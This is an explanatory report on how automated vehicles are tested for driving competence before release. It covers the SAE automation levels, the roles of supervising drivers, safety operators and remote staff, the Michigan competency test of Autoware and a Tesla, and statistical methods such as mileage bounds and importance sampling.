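# Certifying the driving competence of automated vehicles before road release, and who must watch for their failures

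## What are the two ways of releasing an automated vehicle onto the road?

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for at least part of a trip. Nevada passed the first law on such vehicles in 2011. By 2026 they ranged from private cars whose driver must keep watching the road to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Before an automated vehicle enters ordinary traffic, someone has to either establish that it drives well enough or assign a person to catch its mistakes. Companies and regulators have used both methods, usually together.

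*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. In the test, a car is travelling along a two-way street at about 30 km/h when an oncoming vehicle drifts over the centre line into its lane. The car has to move aside, because the other vehicle would keep coming even if the car braked. The researchers generated 51 versions of the encounter, leaving out those in which the car would have had half a second or less to change lanes, and ran each version three times. The collision rate was 71 per cent. The researchers gave the software the true positions of the other vehicles, so faulty sensing does not explain the result.

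A crash in a simulation hurts nobody, but a crash on a street raises the question of who should have prevented it. Either somebody should have found the error before release and kept the vehicle off the road until it was fixed, or somebody should have been watching the vehicle and taken the wheel.

A recent American case involves both approaches. In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes, including some in which the car failed to slow for or avoid vehicles entering its lane. An operator was in the driver's seat each time. The agency still looked first at the car's driving, citing "insufficient competence". In a reply printed in Carrier Management (2026), Avride pointed to the trained operator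 on board, the mostly low speeds and the part other road users had played. According to The Next Web's *Uber's robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months*, the operator tried to intervene in only one of the crashes.

Avride's own account in August, filed as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), suggests that at least some of the incidents happened because the car could veer towards the next lane with too little warning for the operator to react in time, rather than because the operator was not paying attention. The company responded with software updates that restricted the car's sideways manoeuvres and a further update that added a collision warning for the operator.

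### The driving task and where it applies

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International defines the driving task as everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time.

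No system on the market performs this task everywhere. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. It can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The domain for Autoware.Universe was US city streets with a 30 mph limit, during the day, in sunny or cloudy weather. The test results therefore don't show how the software would perform in snow or on a motorway.

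Behavioural competence is the ability to handle a given traffic situation safely, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic or a pedestrian stepping out. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a broader definition, which covers the traffic conditions that an automated driving system will regularly meet and includes lane keeping, obedience to traffic law and reasonable road etiquette. Testers divide this into separate competences, roughly one per situation, and choose the ones that matter in the domain where the vehicle will run. The division is useful because competence in one situation does not guarantee competence in a similar one. Autoware.Universe never hit a pedestrian in 50 test cases at a marked crossing, but it collided in 79 per cent of cases where the pedestrian stepped into the road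 elsewhere.

### Who watches the road, and who acts

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by who must watch the road and who must act.

| Level | Who must watch the road | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver, unprompted, whenever the system errs |
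| 3 | The ADS | The ADS, until it asks a person to take over or the vehicle plainly fails |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS, which also brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it cannot continue |

A Level 2 system is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises it, which in SAE International's usage means both noticing an inappropriate action and correcting it. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay receptive. J3016 explains the difference with the example of a fire alarm, which people hear and react to without having monitored it. The ADS sends a takeover request when it detects a failure or is about to leave its domain, then keeps driving for at least several seconds.

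In the case of the drifting vehicle, a Level 2 driver is supposed to see the danger and swerve. A Level 3 ADS that misjudges the same situation has not detected a failure or reached a limit of its domain, so it does not issue a request to take over, and the person in the seat has no duty to be watching the road. For ordinary driving errors, then, Level 3 already depends on the ADS being competent, much as Level 4 does.

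The levels also describe the roles a manufacturer assigns, without measuring how well anyone fills them. SAE International notes that a driver who neglects the road with cruise control on is still the driver. Likewise, Autoware.Universe is a Level 4 system, even though it failed eight of the fourteen competences on which Liu and colleagues tested it. Critics have complained for years that the levels confuse people. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found a gap between what the levels offer and what these groups understand and need. They also concluded that a clearly better replacement is hard to devise.

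### Four kinds of watcher

The most common watcher is the supervising driver, an ordinary motorist who must watch the road and correct a driver assistance system without being prompted. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford cars running the hands-free BlueCruise system failed to stop for stationary vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes (NTSB, 2026). Many experiments have tested whether people can reliably supervise a machine that seldom errs.

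A fallback user sits in the driver's seat of a Level 3 vehicle and must take over when the ADS prompts them. SAE International gives the example of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams and comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. The fallback user then takes the wheel and drives around the crash.

Developers also employ safety operators, such as Avride's, who are trained to watch an ADS on the road and intervene. J3016 lists five human roles (driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant), but not the safety operator. An Avride car has an ADS designed to perform the whole driving task, and a person in the front seat whose job resembles that of a Level 2 driver. A passenger could not tell from the car's automation level alone that this person was needed.

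Remote staff work at a distance from the vehicle and may not watch it at all. Remote assistance means giving the vehicle advice or information while its ADS keeps driving, whereas remote driving means operating the vehicle from afar. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. It classes someone who monitors the road from beyond line of sight in order to step in at once as a remote driver, even if they don't touch a control. EU law also provides for a "remote intervention operator". This person may take on some of an on-board operator's tasks but may not drive the vehicle, according to the definition that the French transport directorate DGITM (2024) quotes.

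Two incidents involving Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, show how remote assistance works in practice. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote agent in Michigan. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, the question was "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB records that nobody was hit. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent became involved after the collision, calling the emergency services and later giving directions for moving the car to the kerb. Remote assistants can help a vehicle that has stopped and sent a question, but preventing a sudden crash is not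 their job.

### Good driving when nothing is broken

A car can be "safe" in several senses, and tests exist for each. Crash tests measure how well the body, belts and airbags protect people in a collision. Functional safety work checks for malfunctions, such as a sensor that dies, a computer that freezes or a program that fails to register an object. Liu and colleagues distinguish both from behavioural safety, which concerns whether a vehicle in working order makes safe decisions in traffic. For example, if another driver cuts in sharply and the ADS detects the manoeuvre correctly, behavioural safety concerns whether it brakes in time without causing the car behind to run into it.

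Only the last property, driving competence, is at issue here. The other two have established test programmes and standards, and a vehicle can do well in both while driving dangerously. Poor driving is not always easy to distinguish from malfunction. At one simulated junction, Autoware.Universe had a green light for a left turn but slowed and stopped in the middle of the traffic, because its prediction module predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. No component had failed. The module did not take traffic lights into account, a limitation already documented in the software's manual. This could be called either a design defect or poor driving.

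### Permission, and the stages of release

Governments control the sale of vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, a manufacturer needs permission from a public authority before it may sell a vehicle type. The authority examines the design and test results. For an automated vehicle, it may also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The European Union uses type approval, and its Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles.

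Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the standards, without prior government approval. The United States does this for its federal vehicle standards, and NHTSA follows up with investigations and recalls. The Next Web pointed out that the investigation of Avride began because of crash reports, not because the cars had failed a safety standard before they went into service. Neither self-certification nor prior government approval guarantees a check on driving competence unless the standards behind it include one.

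The word "release" is confusing because people use it for three different stages. In public-road testing, a developer runs prototypes in traffic to collect data and find faults, normally with a safety operator on board. In supervised commercial service, customers ride with a safety operator still on board, as Avride began offering in a nine-square-mile part of Dallas in December 2025. In driverless release, nobody in the vehicle has any duty to drive or watch, and at most remote staff stand by. Waymo operates this way, with about 3,000 vehicles and 500,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web.

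The stages are not always distinct in practice. Avride's recall report describes its cars as "retrofitted test vehicles", although they had already been carrying passengers for months. Driver assistance systems are released differently, through ordinary sale to private buyers, and a driver must supervise them whenever they are in use. A claim that a vehicle was "ready for release" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage it refers to and who was still watching the vehicle.

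The dispute over release is about how much driving competence to demonstrate beforehand and how much to leave to someone monitoring the vehicle. Any competence not demonstrated beforehand adds to the monitoring burden, which is the duty to notice the vehicle's driving errors and act on them, and to take the blame if this fails. People who want more proof first can point out that many errors are ordinary. Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90 per cent of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they want independent testing before large-scale deployment. People who would release earlier, with someone watching, can cite the same paper, because it acknowledges that dangerous events are so rare that gathering enough of them takes billions of miles, more than any developer can drive in advance. However, the watcher may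 have little time to act. If an oncoming car drifts across the line, the watcher may have only a second or two, and must spend part of it working out that the automated vehicle will not respond.

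## What would a driving test for an automated vehicle examine?

In a driving test for people, an examiner watches a few manoeuvres in ordinary traffic and decides whether the candidate may drive alone. Several groups have tried to design an equivalent for automated vehicles, which requires some idea of what good driving is. Nobody has settled that even for people. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) note in *Being good (at driving)* that the question is over a century old and that its many answers share no common framing. Test designers have mostly worked around the problem by listing the situations a vehicle must handle, one behavioural competence at a time.

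### From lists to tests

California PATH, a transport research programme, drew up an early list of the minimum behavioural competences for an automated driving system (ADS). A California law of September 2012 gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles until January 2015 to produce rules for automated vehicles. Nowakowski and Shladover, who both worked at PATH, pointed out in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* that the department had just over two years to do this and no history of working on complex technology.

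NHTSA, the federal regulator, cited that set of competences in its 2017 voluntary guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The agency encouraged companies to consider all known competences when designing and testing a vehicle, and added that the full list would depend on the particular automated driving system and its operational design domain. It set no pass mark, and companies could do the testing themselves.

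A year later, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) turned such lists into sample test procedures in a report for NHTSA, *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*. They defined each test by a manoeuvre, the objects or events the vehicle must respond to, the road and weather conditions, and any fault in the system. Their samples included a low-speed merge, a stopped school bus and an oncoming vehicle that strays over the line. They did no physical testing.

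At the University of Michigan, which has a closed test track called Mcity, Peng (2020) worked from a list of 50 scenarios, including roundabouts, open car doors and golf carts. *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test* focuses more on choosing test cases within each scenario than on the number of scenarios. In "pedestrian crosses the road", for example, someone may step out so far ahead that the car need not slow down, or so close that no car could stop. Neither case helps an examiner judge the driving. Peng proposed calculating which cases require the car to respond but still allow it to avoid a collision, dividing them into easy, moderate and hard, and drawing the test from those.

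### One competence, step by step

The Behavioral Competency Test, which Liu and colleagues at Michigan published in October 2026, develops this idea in the most detail. Like a licence test, it covers basic skills in known situations. Liu and colleagues took its 14 competences from a general library of driving skills, choosing ones that suited Autoware.Universe's domain. One is responding to a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in front of the tested vehicle.

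The researchers first reduce the cut-in to two numbers, the distance between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. From then on, the other car keeps a constant speed and does not react to the tested vehicle. This makes the encounter easy to repeat on a track, though real drivers often change speed and react to the cars around them.

Next, Liu and colleagues extract 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a dataset of recorded driving, to find which combinations of distance and speed occur in real traffic. They grade every combination by the least braking that would avoid a collision, and compare that braking with how hard human drivers brake in recorded cut-ins.

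| Risk grade | Braking needed (m/s²) | Share of human drivers who braked harder |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Below 0.27 | Over 80% |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | 10 to 80% |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | 1 to 10% |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | Under 1% |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 | Beyond the limit set for a dry road |

The braking that a case requires gives a rough sense of its risk grade. If the tested vehicle is closing on the other car at speed *v* and the gap is *d*, it must brake at about *v*²/(2*d*), ignoring reaction time. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a gap of 10 metres requires 1.25 m/s² (low risk), 5 metres requires 2.5 m/s² (medium) and 2.5 metres requires 5 m/s² (high). A gap of 1.5 metres requires over 8 m/s². The test leaves out such cases because no vehicle could pass them, and it also leaves out trivial ones.

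The fourth step is to sample cases, because nobody can run every possible cut-in. Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, so each passed case is evidence for a neighbourhood of cases around it. The radius of the neighbourhood is the inverse of the risk, so a hard case covers less and the hard region needs more cases. They add cases until the calculated confidence reaches a target. In the Autoware trial the target was 95 per cent, and the cut-in took 36 cases to reach it.

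Finally, they run each case three times, because the same software can behave differently on each attempt. The vehicle fails a competence if it collides in any run, and it must pass every competence to pass the test.

### What Autoware passed and failed

The full test of Autoware had 783 cases. In the table, a collision rate of zero is a pass and any higher rate is a fail.

| Competence | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
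|---|---|---|
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane, same direction | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a marked crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
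| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 78.8% |

The eight failures differ considerably. Autoware seems to lack any ability to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Liu and colleagues found that it did not steer aside in any of the 153 runs, and its position in the lane shifted by at most 3.4 centimetres. It avoided a collision only when the other vehicle passed narrowly alongside or the run ended before the two met.

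When pedestrians stepped out away from a marked crossing, Autoware braked too late and usually too gently. It began to brake 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after the person stepped out, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 seconds at a marked crossing. Moderate braking would have been enough in the low-risk cases, but 21 of those 27 runs still ended in a collision, so the severity of the test is unlikely to explain the result.

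The left-turn result is closer to the borderline. Seven of the 273 runs ended in a collision, and all seven began with about a second or less to impact. Autoware was already braking, but not hard enough. At least one of these runs would have needed 9.4 m/s² of braking, which is above the test's limit for a dry road, although accelerating out of the way may have avoided the collision. The zero-collision rule is simple and hard to argue with, but it puts this competence in the same category as the pedestrian one, so a regulator who saw only the verdict would miss the difference between them.

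The kind of driver a test like this compares the vehicle with also matters. In his earlier design, Peng set the limit of the hardest cases by assuming a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. He cited research that puts the human average at around 1.3 seconds, and argued that careful people make up for their slower reactions by anticipating trouble. A vehicle that fails only the hardest cases is therefore not necessarily a worse driver than a person.

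Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the results are stronger evidence that the test can find faults than that the industry's vehicles have them.

### How much the fourteen competences cover

The 14 competences match the types of crash that made up 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in 2021 in Washtenaw County, the area around the university. These types include head-on, rear-end, sideswipe and angle collisions, and crashes involving pedestrians. Liu and colleagues call this reasonable coverage but say that 14 competences may not represent everything a vehicle meets in a city.

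The percentage means only that the test contains at least one situation of each crash type, and a rear-end collision, for example, can happen in many ways. The county's crash records also reflect the mistakes of human drivers, and software may fail in other situations. Counting crashes gives no weight to dangerous conduct that rarely ends in one. The 14 do not include a stopped school bus, although Thorn and colleagues had written a sample procedure for one in 2018. Only one competence, the traffic light, tests obedience to traffic law. Autoware passed it even though all 98 of its stops ended beyond the stop line, typically by about a metre.

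### Passing by hanging back

Several of Autoware's passes in the Behavioral Competency Test were due largely to excessive caution, although a vehicle could not pass by never moving. When Autoware followed another car at a steady speed, it stayed between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds behind, whereas Liu and colleagues class 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. At marked crossings it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, Autoware halted in two-thirds of the runs, nearly always more than 5 metres short, and that counted as a pass.

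In the cut-in test, Autoware braked at roughly 2 m/s² in every run, however much braking was needed. That was nearly always enough, because by the researchers' measurements only two of the 108 runs required more than 2 m/s². Over 40 of the runs were in the high-risk grade, which starts at 4.41 m/s², so the encounters may have been gentler in practice than the grading implies. The test also had no vehicle behind Autoware, so it did not penalize unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end collision in real traffic.

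Both Michigan groups recognise the problem. Peng wrote that a vehicle which is safe but won't take a reasonable gap is unacceptable, because it obstructs traffic and may provoke other drivers into taking risks. He noted that in most early crashes involving automated vehicles, another vehicle rear-ended or sideswiped the automated one, often while it was stationary. One possible reason was that the automated vehicles did not behave as other drivers expected. But he added that people under-report minor crashes between ordinary cars, and that some drivers may bully automated ones.

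In two of the roundabout cases, for example, Autoware went ahead of a merging vehicle, then braked almost to a standstill just past the point where their paths met. The other vehicle hit it from behind in all six runs.

Peng's remedy was to mark safety as pass or fail and separately award up to five stars for "roadmanship", meaning how closely the vehicle's conduct resembles normal human driving. He illustrated this with 2,000 left turns observed at one junction. No driver there accepted a gap of under 3 seconds and every driver accepted one of over 7.5 seconds, so a vehicle that waits for much longer gaps would lose stars. The 2026 test keeps part of this idea by sorting each collision-free run into one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the category doesn't affect the verdict.

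The same gap in the pass rule also allows driving that is too bold. Autoware passed the competence for a vehicle drifting in from the next lane, yet in 31 of 108 runs its front end had already drawn level with the other vehicle's rear. It also drove past one stopped vehicle with 24 centimetres to spare. A human examiner would probably have criticised both. If a pass is to mean competent driving, the cautiousness categories need to count towards it, at least at the extremes.

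### Ten cases with a Tesla

Liu and colleagues also took a Tesla Model 3 to the Mcity track, running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance system. They tested its response to a vehicle turning left across its path and to a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing, two competences that Autoware had failed. The turning vehicle and the pedestrian, a child, were dummies on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The only equipment the team fitted to the Tesla was a precise satellite positioning unit, which triggered the platforms to start moving. The car drove at about 20 mph and had to detect the dummies with its own sensors. The team ran five cases for each competence, with every risk grade represented, and the Tesla passed all ten.

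This shows that outsiders can test a commercial car's whole system without its maker's help, including the sensing, which the Autoware simulation bypassed. It also shows that the car can handle these two situations at least some of the time, whereas Autoware failed in most of its runs.

It is much weaker evidence of how reliably the car does so. A car that failed 45 per cent of such cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing five in a row. Autoware faced 99 and 33 cases in the same two competences, three times each. The Tesla test also did not cover the other 12 competences, higher speeds, darkness or rain. Liu and colleagues present the exercise as showing that track testing is feasible, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a certificate for the car.

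### Training to the test

A developer can run a published test case thousands of times and adjust the software until it passes, which is a much larger advantage than a learner driver gains by practising on the examination route. According to Peng, preparing only for known test cases was already common in the testing of simpler driver assistance. He proposed publishing the scenarios but keeping the exact cases secret. Each manufacturer would face different cases drawn at random, with the same number at each level of difficulty to keep the comparison fair.

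This would prevent a developer from memorising 36 cut-ins, but not from practising on cut-ins in general. That may be fine, since a system that has learned to handle the whole range of distances and speeds has acquired the skill. The weak point is that every cut-in in the Michigan test comes from a car that holds its speed and does not react to other traffic. A system could in principle adapt to that pattern while remaining poor with drivers who hesitate or speed up. Varying the other car's behaviour would help, but would make the cases harder to repeat.

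Test cases can also leak by accident. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that a machine-learning system may end up training on its validation data because someone took a shortcut or mismanaged the files. The system may then seem competent when it is partly recalling data it has already seen. Secret test cases only work if someone other than the developer holds them, but NHTSA's 2017 guidance left outside testing optional.

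### Does the comparison with a human licence hold?

Liu and colleagues called their test the Driver Licensing Test in the first version of their study, in May 2025. They have since dropped the name but still compare the test to licensing human drivers. The safety engineers Koopman and Wagner had argued in 2020 that any such comparison leaves out most of what makes human licensing work.

Koopman and Wagner begin by noting that a human driving test does not examine how a candidate would deal with a strange and unstructured situation, or whether they can use common sense to interpret what they see. No fixed test could do this well. Licensing authorities instead assess these abilities indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and a short period in which an official watches the candidate drive. This is good enough because society has long experience of how people's abilities develop,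 and because drivers must carry insurance. The examiner can presume that an 18-year-old who appears competent has the judgement typical of that age. They say no comparable test of "judgment maturity" exists for software.

The contrast between Autoware's two pedestrian results illustrates the point better than any evidence available in 2020. An examiner who watched a learner give way at every marked crossing would assume that the learner would also brake for someone who stepped out further along the road. That assumption is safe for almost any person but was badly wrong for Autoware.

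Defenders of competency testing can reply that the Michigan test caught the problem. It examines each situation separately because its designers don't presume that one skill implies another. Liu and colleagues present it as a baseline, not a complete proof, and pair it with a second test that estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. In its best practice, the industry consortium AVSC (2021) likewise describes behavioural competences as a "starting point for additional assessment" and one contribution to a manufacturer's safety case. Koopman and Wagner themselves regard an operational test as essential to confirm that simulation and analysis are valid. But they reject release on the basis of the test alone, and their proposal adds sound engineering, a strong safety culture and feedback from the road.

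The objection therefore doesn't rule out using the test as a minimum requirement. We can interpret a failure without a theory of machine judgement. If a vehicle hits pedestrians it could have avoided by braking moderately, it should not drive among them unsupervised, whatever else it does well. A simulated test is also cheap enough to repeat after every software update, whereas Koopman and Wagner think collecting full-scale road evidence again each time would probably be unaffordable.

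Even for a single competence, a pass is harder to interpret because the 95 per cent confidence figure depends on the assumption that a vehicle which passes one case will pass similar cases. In their worked example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed case to 1. Autoware was often this consistent. With the left-turning vehicle, every case had the same outcome in all three runs, but outcomes varied with the right-turning vehicle. In the first run, one case began 1.25 seconds from impact, and Autoware hit the other vehicle without braking. In the other two runs, the same case began 1.26 to 1.28 seconds from impact, and Autoware braked and avoided the collision. The method assumes consistency over a smaller range for hard cases like this one, though probably not a range as small as a few hundredths of a second.

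The disagreement is therefore about whether systems that pass the test go on to drive well in situations it did not contain, which researchers could measure. Examiners rely on this being true of people because generations of licensed drivers have demonstrated it. Showing it for automated vehicles would require test results and long road records from many different systems, and the Michigan team has published a full set of results for only one.

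## How much evidence would show that a vehicle crashes rarely enough?

A vehicle could pass every case in a competency test and still crash too often, because the test doesn't measure how frequently dangerous situations arise or how the vehicle copes with situations nobody listed. The most direct way to measure its crash rate is to drive it in traffic and count its crashes. Whether that is practical depends on how many miles it takes.

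### Miles without a crash

Suppose that a vehicle has the same small probability *r* of a given event, such as a death, in every mile it drives, and that each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving *n* miles without the event is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a distance so long that a vehicle with rate *r* would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without the event. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

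*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

The vehicle must therefore drive about three times the average distance between events, and have none.

Michigan has about 3.0 crashes per million miles, so a vehicle would need to drive about 1 million miles without a crash to show that it does better. Deaths are far rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the same formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

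| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The required distance is inversely proportional to the rate being measured, so the outcomes people care about most, which are also the rarest, take the most driving to measure. A vehicle could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still have more fatal ones. Google's early test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an analysis which found that the cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage, but could not reach any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

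Fleets have grown since then. At the same average speed, 3,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet in spring 2026, could cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a fleet that size is already in service, so it would drive those miles after release.

### Once somebody dies

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes no deaths over that distance. A vehicle with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, so a regulator who insisted on a record of no deaths would reject it nearly four times out of five.

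The tester can allow for a given number of deaths by finding the distance over which a vehicle with the same death rate as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of causing that number or fewer.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |
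| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Showing that a vehicle is only slightly better than human drivers takes much more testing. If its true death rate were 20 per cent lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of showing the difference. An 80 per cent chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement were only 5 per cent. If the vehicle's death rate equalled the human one, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

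*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, all in the billions of miles, for relying on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy makes little difference to Kalra and Paddock's totals, since they used that approximation only where they expected more than 30 events. The human benchmark also changes over time, which is a more serious difficulty. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a vehicle that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might not match them at the end.

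### Starting with some confidence

These calculations leave out anything known about the vehicle before the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much prior evidence could reduce the testing needed. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as results come in.

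If simulation and checks on the backup safety systems have made an assessor 90 per cent confident that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1. The road test only has to roughly double those odds to reach 95 per cent confidence, or 19 to 1. About 69 million miles without a death would then support the claim that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

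Zhao and colleagues call their method conservative because the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions about everything else. A single death therefore raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the least favourable assumption is then that a truly safe vehicle would almost never kill anyone.

The saving depends on a very strong belief formed before any road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of this belief could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods if they contain no machine learning. Much of the rest would have to come from simulation.

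### Why ordinary simulation is not enough

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones and endanger nobody, but the same formula applies to both. If simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, nearly all the computing time goes to simulating uneventful driving.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, measured how much driving it took to estimate a crash rate on a simulated motorway. The driving model they tested crashed about as often as American motorway drivers, roughly once in half a million miles. Estimating its crash rate to within 30 per cent took about 44 million runs of 400 metres each, or some 11 million miles. The estimate covered crashes of any severity, and a change to the vehicle could mean repeating the runs.

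Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, trace the problem to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the large number of variables in a traffic scene. Those variables include the position, speed and next move of every road user, so nobody can list the dangerous combinations in advance.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling is a statistical method that makes rare events common in a simulation and then corrects the result. At a hypothetical junction, another driver runs the red light in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The tested car collides with 20 per cent of these drivers and never collides otherwise, so its true collision rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000 encounters. The tester does not know this rate and wants to estimate it.

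First, the tester changes the simulation so that the other driver runs the light in half of all encounters, then simulates 1,000 encounters. About 500 include a red-light runner, and about 100 end in a collision. The tester then weights each collision by the real probability of the other driver's behaviour divided by its simulated probability, which here is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.

| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
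|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Red-light runners | 100 | 500 |
| Collisions | 20 | 100 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated collision rate | 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002 | 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002 |

Both methods give the same answer, but importance sampling produces five times as many collisions in a thousandth of the encounters. If the car also hit someone who had obeyed the light, that collision would get a weight of about 2 (0.9999 / 0.5), because drivers in the altered simulation obey the light about half as often as drivers in real traffic.

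In a longer drive, each altered decision has its own ratio, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. If the simulation alters hundreds of decisions, the weights vary so much that the method loses its advantage. Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. This works because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, about 91.5 per cent of fatal injuries on American roads came from crashes involving one or two vehicles.

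The program chooses which vehicle to alter by scoring every manoeuvre open to each vehicle near the tested car. A manoeuvre's score is how often human drivers make it, multiplied by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The vehicle with the highest total score becomes the challenger, and the program makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles behave normally, and so does the challenger some of the time, as a precaution against errors in the estimates.

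In the motorway experiment, this altered only about 1.6 per cent of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres. It cut the number of runs needed by a factor of about 500 for the first driving model and about 6,000 for a second, safer one. The second model crashed in nearly 5 per cent of the altered runs, but its weighted rate was about one crash in 6 million runs. The weighted rates for each of five crash types agreed with those from ordinary simulation, within the precision of the experiment.

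The weak point is the estimated chance of a crash. The tester usually does not know how the tested system will react, so the calculation uses a standard model of human driving instead. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less efficient when this model differs from the real system. A system with an odd fault might crash in situations that the model handles easily, and the program would not make those situations more common. The estimated crash rate would still be right on average over enough runs, but a test of ordinary length could miss the fault.

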